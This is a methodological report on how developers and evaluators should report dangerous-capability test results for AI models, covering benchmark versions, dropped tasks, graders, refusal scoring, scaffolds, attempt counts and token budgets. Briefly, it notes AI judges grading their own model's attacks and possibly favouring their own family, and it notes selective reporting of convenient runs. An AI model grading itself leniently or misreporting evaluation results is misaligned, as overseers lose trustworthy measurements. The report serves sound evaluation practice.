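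Canada's AI safety institute wrote a companion piece on disclosure, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the federal innovation department, ISED. At a minimum, it recommends reporting the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. More checklists should include conflicts of interest, since a developer's incentives can differ from test to test. The piece also recommends withholding dangerous test material, methods for breaking safeguards, and enough of the questions to stop future models from training on them.

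ISED's list is short, but its entries are too general to check. It includes the model version and any settings that could affect the results, and gives temperature and prompts as examples. Two evaluators could both claim to have complied even if only one reported the token limit.

| Item | McCaslin and colleagues | International Network | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
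| Active safeguards | Yes | Yes | No separate item |
| Reasoning effort | No separate item | Yes | No separate item |
| Attempts and how they combine | Number of runs and summary statistics | Yes | No separate item |
| How refusals count in the score | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item |
| Human baseline | Yes, or a reason for its absence | Only as advice on choosing a test | No separate item |
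| Uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conflicts of interest | No separate item | No separate item | Yes |
| Evidence that would change the conclusion | Yes | Outside its scope | No separate item |

None of the three checklists has a separate item for how refusals were scored, even though that choice alone can change which model ranks first. Developers could explain it in an entry on the scoring method, but they may not think to.

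The companies have also published advice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, which it defines as tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of specific capabilities. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus passes a safety evaluation, but on a capability test the same refusal doesn't show whether the model could give the explanation. A template for safety evaluations would therefore need changes before anyone used it for dangerous capabilities.

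### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reed and colleagues read three documents closely. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues instead checked almost 102,000 results automatically. Their data on test runs came from Every Eval Ever, a public database with a standard format for recording how someone ran a test and the resulting score. The results come from programs that convert the output of common test software, programs that copy scores from public leaderboards, and volunteers who submit results directly. The collection covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

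Reuel and colleagues grouped the results by model, benchmark and type of score, which gave 50,461 combinations. They then checked whether each combination reported the few settings needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, these are only the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the maximum number of tokens. Tests of agents also need the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one of these fields was empty in 96.5% of the combinations. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the evaluation plan and the run limits were always missing.

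The database held results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' entries had none of the basic settings filled in, while the outsiders' entries had 16.6% of them.

The audit also compared scores when more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these 181 groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. The gaps suggest that missing details hide real differences in set-up, though chance could account for some of them. If a benchmark has 100 questions and the model has an even chance of getting each one right on every run, two runs with identical settings would differ by more than five percentage points about 44% of the time. With 1,000 questions, that falls to about 2%. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold ignores this kind of variation. The 181 groups are also a tiny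 and probably unusual part of the data, since 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party.

Most results in the audit have nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks, because it covers benchmarks in general, including mathematics and coding. Many dangerous-capability tests are also private, so they are unlikely to appear in a public database. We therefore can't tell from the 96.5% figure whether developers report these tests better than ordinary ones, perhaps because regulators and critics read the reports more closely, or worse, perhaps because developers have more to hide.

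A field missing from the database may also still be in the original report. A program that copies a score from a leaderboard gets the number but not the settings that the developer described in a PDF. Such gaps could have lowered the audit's documentation figure considerably. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the required information, or three of 28 fields. Many of the 28 fields come from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, and Reuel and colleagues could match only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to an entry there. For the other two-thirds, those fields would be empty however well the benchmark's creators had documented it.

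Reuel and colleagues reply that the gaps are in the public record, and that any platform drawing on the same sources would find them too. That defence is fair if the question is what a reader can find without searching, but it doesn't establish that developers failed to publish the information. Reed and colleagues' audit is better evidence on that point because they read the reports themselves, although they read only three.

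### Filling in a form or saving the log

The two projects also disagree about what a reporting standard should look like. STREAM is a list that people fill in by hand. Reuel and colleagues think this approach has already failed. In their view, checklists are burdensome, repeat work that teams have done for their model reports, and leave the information scattered across documents that are hard to compare. They would rather have software collect the details and show readers what is missing. Their system has no pass mark and does not require every field to be filled in.

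McCaslin and colleagues think a checklist can save work. Companies prepare model reports in a hurry, often with input from several teams and outside testers, and with a common template everyone knows what to write down. Neither side has tested its claim by giving developers a form or a logging tool and measuring what they then report.

The Evaluation Cards data offer some support for each view. The field for whether a model or benchmark is still in active use depends entirely on developers volunteering the answer, and it was always empty. Critics of forms would predict this, though the system is so new that few developers may have known about the field. However, the limits for agent tests were also always missing, even though the database was built around automatic conversion. Software can only pass on a setting if the original program saved it and someone released the file.

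By a rough count, software could supply most of the answer for about ten of STREAM's 28 criteria, including the number of questions, the model version, the grading model and the number of runs. For these, a log is more trustworthy than a form because it contains the actual prompt, while someone completing a form can just write "standard prompting". The International Network wants evaluators to label every log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. A complete set of labelled logs would show whether a developer had run a test ten times and chosen the most convenient result, which a form would reveal only if the developer admitted it.

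A full automatic record of a dangerous-capability test contains the questions and the model's answers, which could be unsafe to publish if the test is about biological weapons. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) argues that open tasks and shared tools make evaluations more comparable and easier to scrutinise. Developers of dangerous-capability tests can share the tools, but often not the tasks. A partial solution is to publish only the settings from the log and give the rest to a trusted outsider.

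Other items will always need a person to fill them in, because no program can determine how a company recruited its human experts, which results would have changed its conclusions, or whether its staff disagreed about what a score meant. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. The risk seems greatest for items like these, because stock phrases are easy to write and hard to check.

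It makes sense to have software record the settings and leave people to explain the choices. A log could have shown that GPT-5.6 was tested on only 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench challenges, but a person had to explain why the other six were missing.

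## Items that identify the test and the model

Before comparing two scores, a reader has to know that they come from the same test and which models produced them. Four items provide this information: the benchmark's name and version, the task subset, the scoring rule and grader, and the model variant. The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues covers part of each item, but comparing two companies' scores requires more detail.

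| Item | What STREAM asks for | What a comparison also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and version | The benchmark's name and its designers' institution | The exact release |
| Task subset | The number of tasks run and, for full credit, the total and how the developer chose among them | Which tasks the developer dropped, and whether it had seen results by then |
| Scoring rule and grader | The answer format, the grader, any check on the grader and, for full credit, departures from the designers' method | The exact condition for a pass, and whether one grader marked every model |
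| Model variant | The version tested, its relation to the released model, the active safeguards and, for full credit, the extent of refusals | How refusals count in the score |

### Benchmark name and version

One benchmark name can cover several tests. In Evaluation Cards, their system for displaying test results, Reuel and colleagues therefore give each score an address with five levels:

- **Family:** a group of related benchmarks
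- **Composite:** a named collection that combines several benchmarks, if the score comes from one
- **Benchmark:** a single test with its own tasks and scoring method
- **Split:** a part of the benchmark, such as its algebra questions
- **Metric:** the scoring rule, such as accuracy

Their example is the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. The score's full label lists, in order, the MATH family, a composite by Artificial Analysis (a company that compares models), the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced-math split and the metric, accuracy. A reader who sees only "MATH" might compare the figure with a score on quite different problems. The same can happen with SecureBio's virology test, since SecureBio reports separate scores for the full set and for the questions without images.

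The five-level address does not include the benchmark's release, so it can be identical for scores that are not comparable. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that lets people re-grade old runs with new grading code. When the benchmark's maintainers corrected the grading of the banking tasks, they warned that old and new scores were not comparable. Re-grading the same runs reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

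A report should therefore state:

> Benchmark: [family, composite if any, benchmark, split, metric]. Release: [version number, date or code commit]. Changes by the tester: [none, or a list].

A code commit is an identifier for one exact saved state of a program.

Two model reports from September 2026 show why reports should name the benchmark release they used. Both cover ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that involve turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) specifies the updated "v1" release, which keeps the test environment offline and stops the model from installing software during a run. Anthropic's entry for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same 869 tasks but doesn't name a release. Readers can't tell whether Mythos was tested under the same restrictions, so they can't safely compare its result with Astra's.

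Benchmarks also need correcting, and designers differ on when a corrected test is still the same test. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious add-ons for AI agents, a clearer description leaves old results comparable, but a corrected label requires a new release. *EvEMTBench* (2026), which covers the protection of power grids, has a similar rule and also allows additions, which can leave old results valid because the benchmark has no overall score. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use, has the strictest rule of the three. Its results are comparable only within one official release, which fixes the tasks, the code, the websites and the operating-system images.

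A sensible general rule is that a test has changed if the same model could now get a different score for a reason other than chance. Changing an answer key, the grading code or the test environment meets that condition, as does adding tasks to a benchmark that reports one overall percentage, but rewording the documentation doesn't.

Following this strict rule can be expensive, because each correction makes old scores obsolete until someone reruns the old models, some of which may no longer be available. Publishing results for each task would reduce the loss. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes corrections to a test of office work that raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57% with no change in the model. The corrections affected only about 14% of the tasks, so old and new results could still be compared on the rest.

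SecureBio's virology test is a harder case. Anthropic updated its version of the test so that newer models could use their settings for thinking and effort, and judged the new version equivalent to the old one. But the two versions rank two of its models differently:

| Model | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not reported | 0.58 |

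Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and chance may well explain them. Still, a reader would see a slight decline when comparing Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5's old score, but an improvement when using the updated score. Anthropic avoided this problem by publishing both sets of scores. Developers who say that an update makes no difference should also publish both.

Private tests often have no public version number. Their owners could publish a hash, a short string calculated from the test files that changes if anyone alters a single character. If two reports list the same hash, the same files were used for both, and readers can check this without seeing the dangerous questions. A different hash shows only that something in the files changed, perhaps just a corrected typo.

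### Task subset

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench challenge it was given, in every trial. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges, but Anthropic ran only 35 because of infrastructure limits. The newsletter kenhuangus then described Cybench as "a benchmark of 35 CTF challenges" (CTF, or capture the flag, is a type of hacking contest). Its readers would naturally take the 100% as a score on the whole test. If the model had failed the other five challenges, it would have scored 87.5%.

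The total got lost in the retelling, which is less likely if it always appears right beside the score:

> We scored [number] of the [total] tasks in this release, chosen by [taking all tasks, random draw or stated rule]. Before the run, we dropped [which tasks and why]. After the run began, we dropped [which tasks and why]. If the tasks dropped after the run began count as failures, the score is [score].

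An invented example shows why the reasons and the timing matter. A benchmark has 40 tasks, of which 20 are easy, 12 are moderate and 8 are hard. Three of the hard tasks are broken, so no model can pass them. Model A solves 18 easy tasks, 6 moderate ones and no hard ones. Model B solves 15 easy tasks, 5 moderate ones and all 5 of the hard ones that work.

| Tasks counted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
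| All 40 | 24 of 40 (60.0%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Without the 3 broken tasks | 24 of 37 (64.9%) | 25 of 37 (67.6%) |
| Without all 8 hard tasks | 24 of 32 (75.0%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |

Dropping the hard tasks raises A's score by 15 points and puts it ahead of B, although neither model has changed. Dropping only the broken tasks is fair and keeps B ahead, as long as both developers do it. If only A's developer drops them, even in good faith, A appears to lead by 64.9% to 62.5%.

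The number of tasks isn't always enough to identify a test, since two developers can each run 35 of 40 challenges and leave out different ones. OpenAI handles this well in its entry for PostTrainBench Lite, which tests whether a model can improve other models by training them. OpenAI lists all 12 model-task combinations it took from the full suite, although it doesn't give the suite's size.

Tasks found to be broken after a run are difficult to handle. Keeping them makes the score less accurate, but testers have more reason to investigate failures than passes, so they may remove only the faulty tasks that lowered the score. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, but five tasks wrongly fail it and five others wrongly pass it. Removing only the five wrong failures raises the score to 63.2% (60 of 95), while removing all ten faulty tasks gives 61.1% (55 of 90). A tester who drops tasks after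 a run should report whether the search for faults included tasks the model passed.

A task may crash because the tester's server failed or because the model filled up the disk, and the tester may not know which. Counting crashed tasks as failures at least gives readers a lower bound on the model's success rate.

### Scoring rule and grader

OpenAI and Anthropic both report a figure called "Cap Percent" or "Cap%" for ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, 16 flags mark progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. OpenAI counts the different flags a model captures across five attempts, and awards all 16 if any attempt runs such code. Anthropic counts the flags captured over three randomly chosen attempts.

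A model with a 30% chance of capturing a certain flag on each independent attempt would capture it about 66% of the time in three attempts and about 83% of the time in five. The name of the metric is therefore not enough, and a report needs the rule itself:

> Answer format: [format]. Pass condition: [exact condition]. Partial credit: [none, or the rule]. Differences from the designers' method: [none, or a list]. Grader: [program, people or named model]. Same grader for every model compared: [yes or no]. Grader check: [who] checked [number] passes and found [number] errors, and checked [number] failures and found [number] errors.

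The entry on the designers' method is needed for cases like ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures. OpenAI rewrote 108 of its questions to require short written answers, which makes the test harder and more realistic. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36% on this version, which is weak evidence of how it would score on the original. OpenAI calls its version "ProtocolQA Open-Ended", so an attentive reader will notice the change.

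An unchecked grader can distort results more than an unusual format can. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports on a benchmark for AI agents in which a faulty grader relied on the state of the reference solution. Of 4,320 runs, 94.3% passed under the original grading, but only 65.5% passed after correction. The error added 24.0 points to one agent's score and 33.6 to another's, so readers couldn't fix the comparison by subtracting the same amount from every score. Checking a modest random sample of passes would probably have exposed the fault, since about three in ten were wrong.

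Dangerous-capability tests have grader problems too. SEC-bench Pro asks models to find flaws in JavaScript engines. OpenAI used the benchmark's public grader for GPT-5.6 Sol but later found that it couldn't accurately trace a crash to the intended flaw. For Astra, OpenAI had another AI agent investigate the cause of each crash instead. It explained the change and reported that it had used the May 2026 release of the benchmark. A reader who checked only that the release matched would still be comparing scores from two different graders.

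On ExploitGym, an AI judge decides whether a successful attack used the intended flaw. Anthropic discloses that the judge was always the model under test, so Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 each judged their own attacks. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders favour models from their own family. Even unbiased judges may differ in strictness, and here each model had a different judge. The ExploitGym team had checked its judging method against expert-reviewed runs, but that doesn't establish that every new model applies the method equally well.

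The report must also give the grading rule that the testers used. Anthropic had to correct its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the card described a grading change that was not yet part of the published runs on BenchCAD, a test unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Copying the rule from the run's records would prevent such mistakes.

Some attempts have no obviously correct score. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a known flaw and the patch that fixed it. Astra failed to exploit that flaw but took control using another that had appeared in its training data. This is a success to someone worried about attacks, but a failure to someone measuring whether a model can develop an attack from a given flaw. OpenAI gives full credit for any attempt that runs arbitrary code, and warns that flaws recalled from training data may have inflated Astra's score of 100%. ExploitGym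 requires the model to exploit the intended flaw, so the same attack would not count there. Either rule is defensible if the report states which one applied.

### Model variant and refusals

When refusals count as failures, a model that refuses dangerous questions can get a low score even if it knows the answers. A model that refuses a share *r* of the questions and answers a share *a* of the rest correctly scores *a*(1 − *r*). A score of 6% could come from a model that answers everything and gets 6% right, or from one that refuses 90% and gets 60% of the rest right.

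Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for example, refused more than 90% of the questions in SecureBio's test on human pathogens. If refusals counted as failures, it could not have scored above 10%. On the questions it did answer, its score was higher than the 64.7% of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which refused almost nothing. That doesn't establish that Opus 4 was more capable in this subject, because the few questions it answered may have been easier. SecureBio sensibly fades the data points of models that refused more than a quarter of a test and adds a warning sign where refusals exceeded 90%.

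There are three common ways to count refusals. For a test with *N* questions, *C* correct answers and *R* refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Formula | GPT-6 Astra on the virology test |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | *C*/*N* | 55.78% |
| Leave out | *C*/(*N* − *R*) | About 60.2% |
| Count as successes | (*C* + *R*)/*N* | 63.11% |

OpenAI published the 55.78% and 63.11% figures. If every refusal originally scored zero, the gap between them implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions, and dividing 55.78% by the remaining 92.7% gives the middle figure.

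The names of these scores are easy to confuse. OpenAI's "refusal-adjusted" score counts refusals as successes, while SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" score excludes them. SecureBio measured a refusal-corrected 57.8% for a pre-release version of Astra. This is lower than the 60.2% that OpenAI's run gives under SecureBio's method, though higher than OpenAI's 55.78%.

The choice doesn't always matter. In three of the four tests of help for novices, Astra is on the same side of OpenAI's threshold under either of the company's treatments. The exception is the test of unwritten laboratory know-how, described earlier.

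The entry for the model should read:

> We tested [model, exact version and date], which [is identical to the released model, or differs from it in these ways]. The active safeguards were [refusal training, filters, switching to another model]. Out of [number] questions, the model refused [number] and filters blocked [number]. We identified these refusals by [method]. The score was [score] with refusals counted as failures, [score] with them left out, and [score] with them counted as successes.

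Developers should give the same details for older models in a comparison. OpenAI warns that its figures for previously launched models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the figures it published at launch.

Claude Mythos 5.1's report shows how easily it can become unclear which version of a model was tested. Anthropic states in its summary of the risk evaluations that it ran all of them on the final version, but says a few pages later that several scores on tests prone to refusals came from an earlier helpful-only version. The virology test is prone to refusals, so a reader can't tell which version scored 0.58 on it.

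Safeguards can replace the model under test. On most interfaces, Claude Fable 5.1, the restricted form of Mythos 5.1, passes flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this happened consistently across its hacking tests, which made Fable's performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. A hacking score for Fable would help show what the public can do with the product, but it would reveal almost nothing about the underlying model's ability. Anthropic reports only Mythos's scores, with safeguards off.

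*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, treats knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of answers as three separate measurements, none of which determines the others. If a model refuses, a single score combines at least its knowledge and its resistance to misuse. A lower score for a new model may therefore mean that it has less knowledge or just that it refuses more.

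Developers can test a helpful-only version to avoid refusals, but removing the refusal training can also change how well a model performs. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary version of OpenAI's Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored higher, 0.45 to 0.42. McCaslin and colleagues note that the safeguarded version of OpenAI's o1 also beat the unsafeguarded one on two chemical and biological tests. Neither version reliably shows the upper limit of what a model can do, so the report should include both scores where they exist.

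Refusals are hardest to count when the response also contains an answer. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 on designing proteins with possible harmful uses, the model would decline, suggest a harmless alternative and then name tools that also solved the original task. On one of the nine tasks, every run included a refusal, yet the average score was above zero. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score excludes every run with a refusal, even if the model went on to complete the task. Counting these runs as failures would also hide help that the user had received.

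It is better to grade everything the model produces and record separately whether it refused. The report can give the number of runs in each of four groups: refused and failed, refused but passed, answered and failed, answered and passed. Readers can use those numbers to calculate any of the usual scores and to see how often the model's output passed despite a refusal.

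## Items that describe the run: harness, scaffold, attempts and budgets

The same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on the software around it and how long it is allowed to work. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% in the standard one. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by putting a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and it does not involve weapons or hacking. The gap may not be the same size on dangerous-capability tests, but its cause could affect any test in which a model works through many steps.

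*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers two setups that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, described when it tested an earlier model. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. In the provider adapter setup, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condenses the conversation when it gets long (compaction). ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

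| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

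The adapter raised the score at every level and made the run cheaper, presumably because the model no longer had to repeat its reasoning on each move.

The setup can also change which model comes first. In the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list with one ARC-AGI-3 figure per entry, shows Astra ahead by 100% to 97.72%. Fable's 97.72% must come from something other than the standard setup, probably an adapter for Anthropic's models. By the rule proposed earlier, a reversal like this is enough to put an item on a minimum list, although the evidence is imperfect because each company's adapter is different.

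Readers who don't know about the two setups can badly misjudge progress. The same list gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, an apparent gain of 92 points in under two months. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, as The Decoder reported, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The introduction to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9%.

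### Where the harness ends and the scaffold begins

ARC Prize calls both setups harnesses, but they differ mainly in what stays in the model's memory, which is part of the scaffold. To see the difference between a harness and a scaffold, suppose an agent has to hack into a web application and retrieve a secret string called a flag.

The harness starts the vulnerable application and a separate attacking machine and cuts both off from the internet. It supplies the task description, starts the clock and counts tokens. When the agent submits a flag, the harness compares it with the correct flag, records the result and resets both machines for the next attempt.

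The scaffold adds its own instructions to the task description and sends both to the model. When the model returns a command, the scaffold runs it on the attacking machine, trims the output if it is long, adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. It may also summarise the conversation, let the model keep notes or have a second model check the plan.

One way to tell the harness from the scaffold is to imagine a human hacker taking the test. She would still need the target, the attacking machine, the clock and the flag checker, so those belong to the harness. Passing along the output of each command and keeping track of earlier steps belong to the scaffold, because she could do both herself. Some items are harder to place, such as the hacking programs. She would want the same ones, which makes them part of the harness by this reasoning, but most people would list them among the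 agent's tools. It doesn't much matter which entry covers them, as long as one does.

### Harness

The entry for the harness should read:

> The harness was [name, and version or code commit]. Each attempt ran on [processor, memory and disk] with [network access]. The model ran on [company's or tester's own servers], [uncompressed, or compressed in this way], with a context limit of [number] tokens. Infrastructure faults affected [number] attempts, which we [reran, counted as failures or dropped].

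The entry should include hardware because an agent's tools depend on it. If the attacking machine has too little memory, a password-cracking program may crash, and the harness records a failure that has little to do with the model. If this happens on 6 of 100 tasks and the model would otherwise have solved three of them, its score drops by three points, more than the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC Prize's list. A developer with bigger machines would gain those three points without a better model.

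In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University draw on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. They found that agents often handled time-outs and malformed replies from other software well, but could fail when the same request was worded differently. An agent can retry after a time-out, but it can do nothing about a machine that shuts down during an attempt.

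The International Network warns that compression, bugs in the serving software and badly configured prompt templates can all weaken a model in ways that don't show in the overall score. The risk is greatest when evaluators host the model themselves. The Network suggests running a small sample first and comparing the results with published scores.

These facts take up little room. The abstract of Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) reports a score of 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard alongside the hardware, one RTX PRO 6000 graphics card, and the nine-hour time limit. It also names the model, the agent software and the compression methods used to make the model fit.

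### Scaffold and tools

In July 2026 OpenAI ran its own experiment with retained reasoning and compaction, the two features that later made up the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

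The closest evidence from biology is the reversal between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Wang and colleagues' test, described earlier, though the reversal may be partly due to chance.

Tools matter as well as memory. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third setup, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players it had tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The entry for the scaffold should therefore cover tools, memory and control:

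> We used [scaffold name and version], which is [public or private]. The model had [list of tools], and the human comparison group had [the same tools, or these]. Between steps, the model kept [what it keeps], and the scaffold shortened long conversations by [method]. [One model or several] controlled each attempt, which ended when [condition]. The instructions were [full text, or a summary]. We did [no tuning, or tuning on these tasks].

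Tuning is in the entry because a scaffold that its makers adjusted on the test's own tasks may do worse on new ones.

Another team couldn't rebuild the scaffold from an entry this short. Frieder attributes the system's results to many design and training choices rather than any single component, and the same is probably true of most scaffolds for dangerous-capability tests. But readers who want to compare two scores only need to know whether the scaffolds were the same and, if not, what the main differences were.

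### When the scaffold is a trade secret

Developers may have fair reasons to withhold a scaffold's code and full prompts, because the scaffold is proprietary or because a good hacking scaffold would help attackers. They can still report most of the entry. OpenAI publicised its two settings, and ARC Prize described the provider adapter in a single sentence that reveals no code to competitors. The adapter accounts for gaps of 36 to 81 points in GPT-6 Astra's scores, depending on the level of effort.

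A developer with a private scaffold could still state:

- the kinds of tools, such as a command line, a browser or a debugger
- whether the model keeps its reasoning between steps, and whether the scaffold summarises old material
- how many models work together
- whether anyone tuned the scaffold on tasks that count towards the score
- a hash of the code and prompts

Readers could use the hash to confirm that this year's model and last year's had the same scaffold, without seeing the scaffold itself. The developer could also report the model's score in a public scaffold to show how much the private one adds. If even the list of tools is too sensitive to publish, an independent party could look at it and vouch for the rest of the entry.

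Outside testers may not know every detail of the setup they are using. For example, ARC Prize's adapter preserves reasoning for OpenAI's models, but ARC Prize can't see that reasoning because OpenAI hides it. A tester in that position can report which settings were on and when, but not what the preserved reasoning contained.

### Attempts

GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench "within four attempts", according to the programmer Simon Willison's summary of OpenAI's results. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. If the attempts were independent, Astra's average success rate on a single attempt could be between about 70% and 99.2%. It would be about 70% if every task were equally hard, because a model that fails 30% of the time fails four times in a row 0.8% of the time. It would be 99.2% if Astra always solved some tasks and never the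 others.

Success within *k* attempts usually goes by the name pass@*k*. A tester could try each task *k* times and check whether any attempt worked, but it is better to run more attempts than that and use them all. Suppose a model succeeds in *c* out of *n* runs of a task, and we pick *k* of those runs at random. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Of these choices, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failures. The chance that a random choice contains at least one success is therefore:

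pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If a task has 2 successes in 10 runs, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 8/10, or 20%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

Over many repetitions of the experiment, the formula is right on average, while calculating directly from the observed 20% gives answers that are too low on average. The direct calculation, 1 − 0.8⁵, gives 67%, which would be correct if the model's true success rate were exactly 20%, but ten runs provide only an estimate of that rate. Neither method is precise for a single task. With one success in ten runs instead of two, the formula gives 50%, and with three it gives 92%.

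Testers sometimes report best-of-*N*, which is easy to confuse with pass@*k*. In best-of-*N*, a selector (a person or program) picks one of *N* attempts without seeing the answer key, and only that attempt counts. The score can't be higher than pass@*N*, because the selector can pick a success only if at least one attempt succeeded. In the example, if the selector picks a success 60% of the time when there is one, best-of-5 is about 47%.

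A stricter rule than pass@*k* requires all *k* tries to succeed. For a task with *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimated chance of this is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass@5 is 100%, since any five of those runs must include a success, but the chance that all five succeed is 22%.

Each rule suits a different question about risk.

| Rule | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
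| Average of single attempts | How often does one try work? | A user asks once and acts on the answer |
| At least one success in *k* | Can someone succeed who can keep trying and can tell when it works? | An attacker tries exploits on a copy of the target |
| Best of *N* | Can someone succeed who must choose one answer without testing them all? | A novice has ten laboratory plans and materials for one |
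| Success in all *k* | Can someone depend on the model when a single failure ruins the plan? | An intruder whose first mistake sets off an alarm |

The rule can determine which model looks more dangerous. For example, model A might always solve the same 72 of 100 tasks and never solve the rest, while model B has a 70% chance of solving each task.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of single attempts | 72% | 70% |
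| At least one success in five | 72% | 99.8% |
| Success in all five | 72% | 17% |

Model A is slightly ahead on single attempts and far ahead if every attempt must succeed, but B is far ahead if one success is enough. The Princeton researchers, who run each task five times, point out that ordinary accuracy can't distinguish these two kinds of model. In their data on models released from early 2024 to late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. A high pass@*k* is therefore poor evidence that a model will succeed every time.

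The entry should read:

> We made [number] attempts per task, each from a fresh start, [with or without] information from earlier attempts. The score is based on [the average of single attempts; at least one success in *k* attempts; one attempt out of *N*, chosen by this method; or success in all *k* attempts]. [Table or file] lists the number of successes on each task. We ran the complete benchmark [number] times, including unreported runs.

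Without the words about a fresh start, "within four attempts" could mean either four separate tries or four submissions in one session, where the model learns from each rejection.

The table of successes is the most useful part because readers can use it to calculate any of these scores except best-of-*N*, for any *k* up to the number of attempts. For example, OpenAI's ExploitBench score combines the flags from five attempts, while Anthropic's combines three. If OpenAI published how many attempts captured each flag, readers could calculate how many flags three attempts would have captured on average, which would remove at least that difference between the two scores. Developers of private tests can publish the counts without describing the tasks.

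### Budget

A small token budget can hide an ability completely. When UK AISI tested agents on a collection of narrow hacking tasks, the agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Some tasks took up to 50 million. The latest models improved further with budgets above 100 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by around 25%.

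In the hacking tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens per attempt, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Thorough testing therefore takes many tokens. If going from 1 million to 2 million tokens per attempt adds five points, gaining another five at 32 million takes an extra 32 million. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that larger ones could shift the curves.

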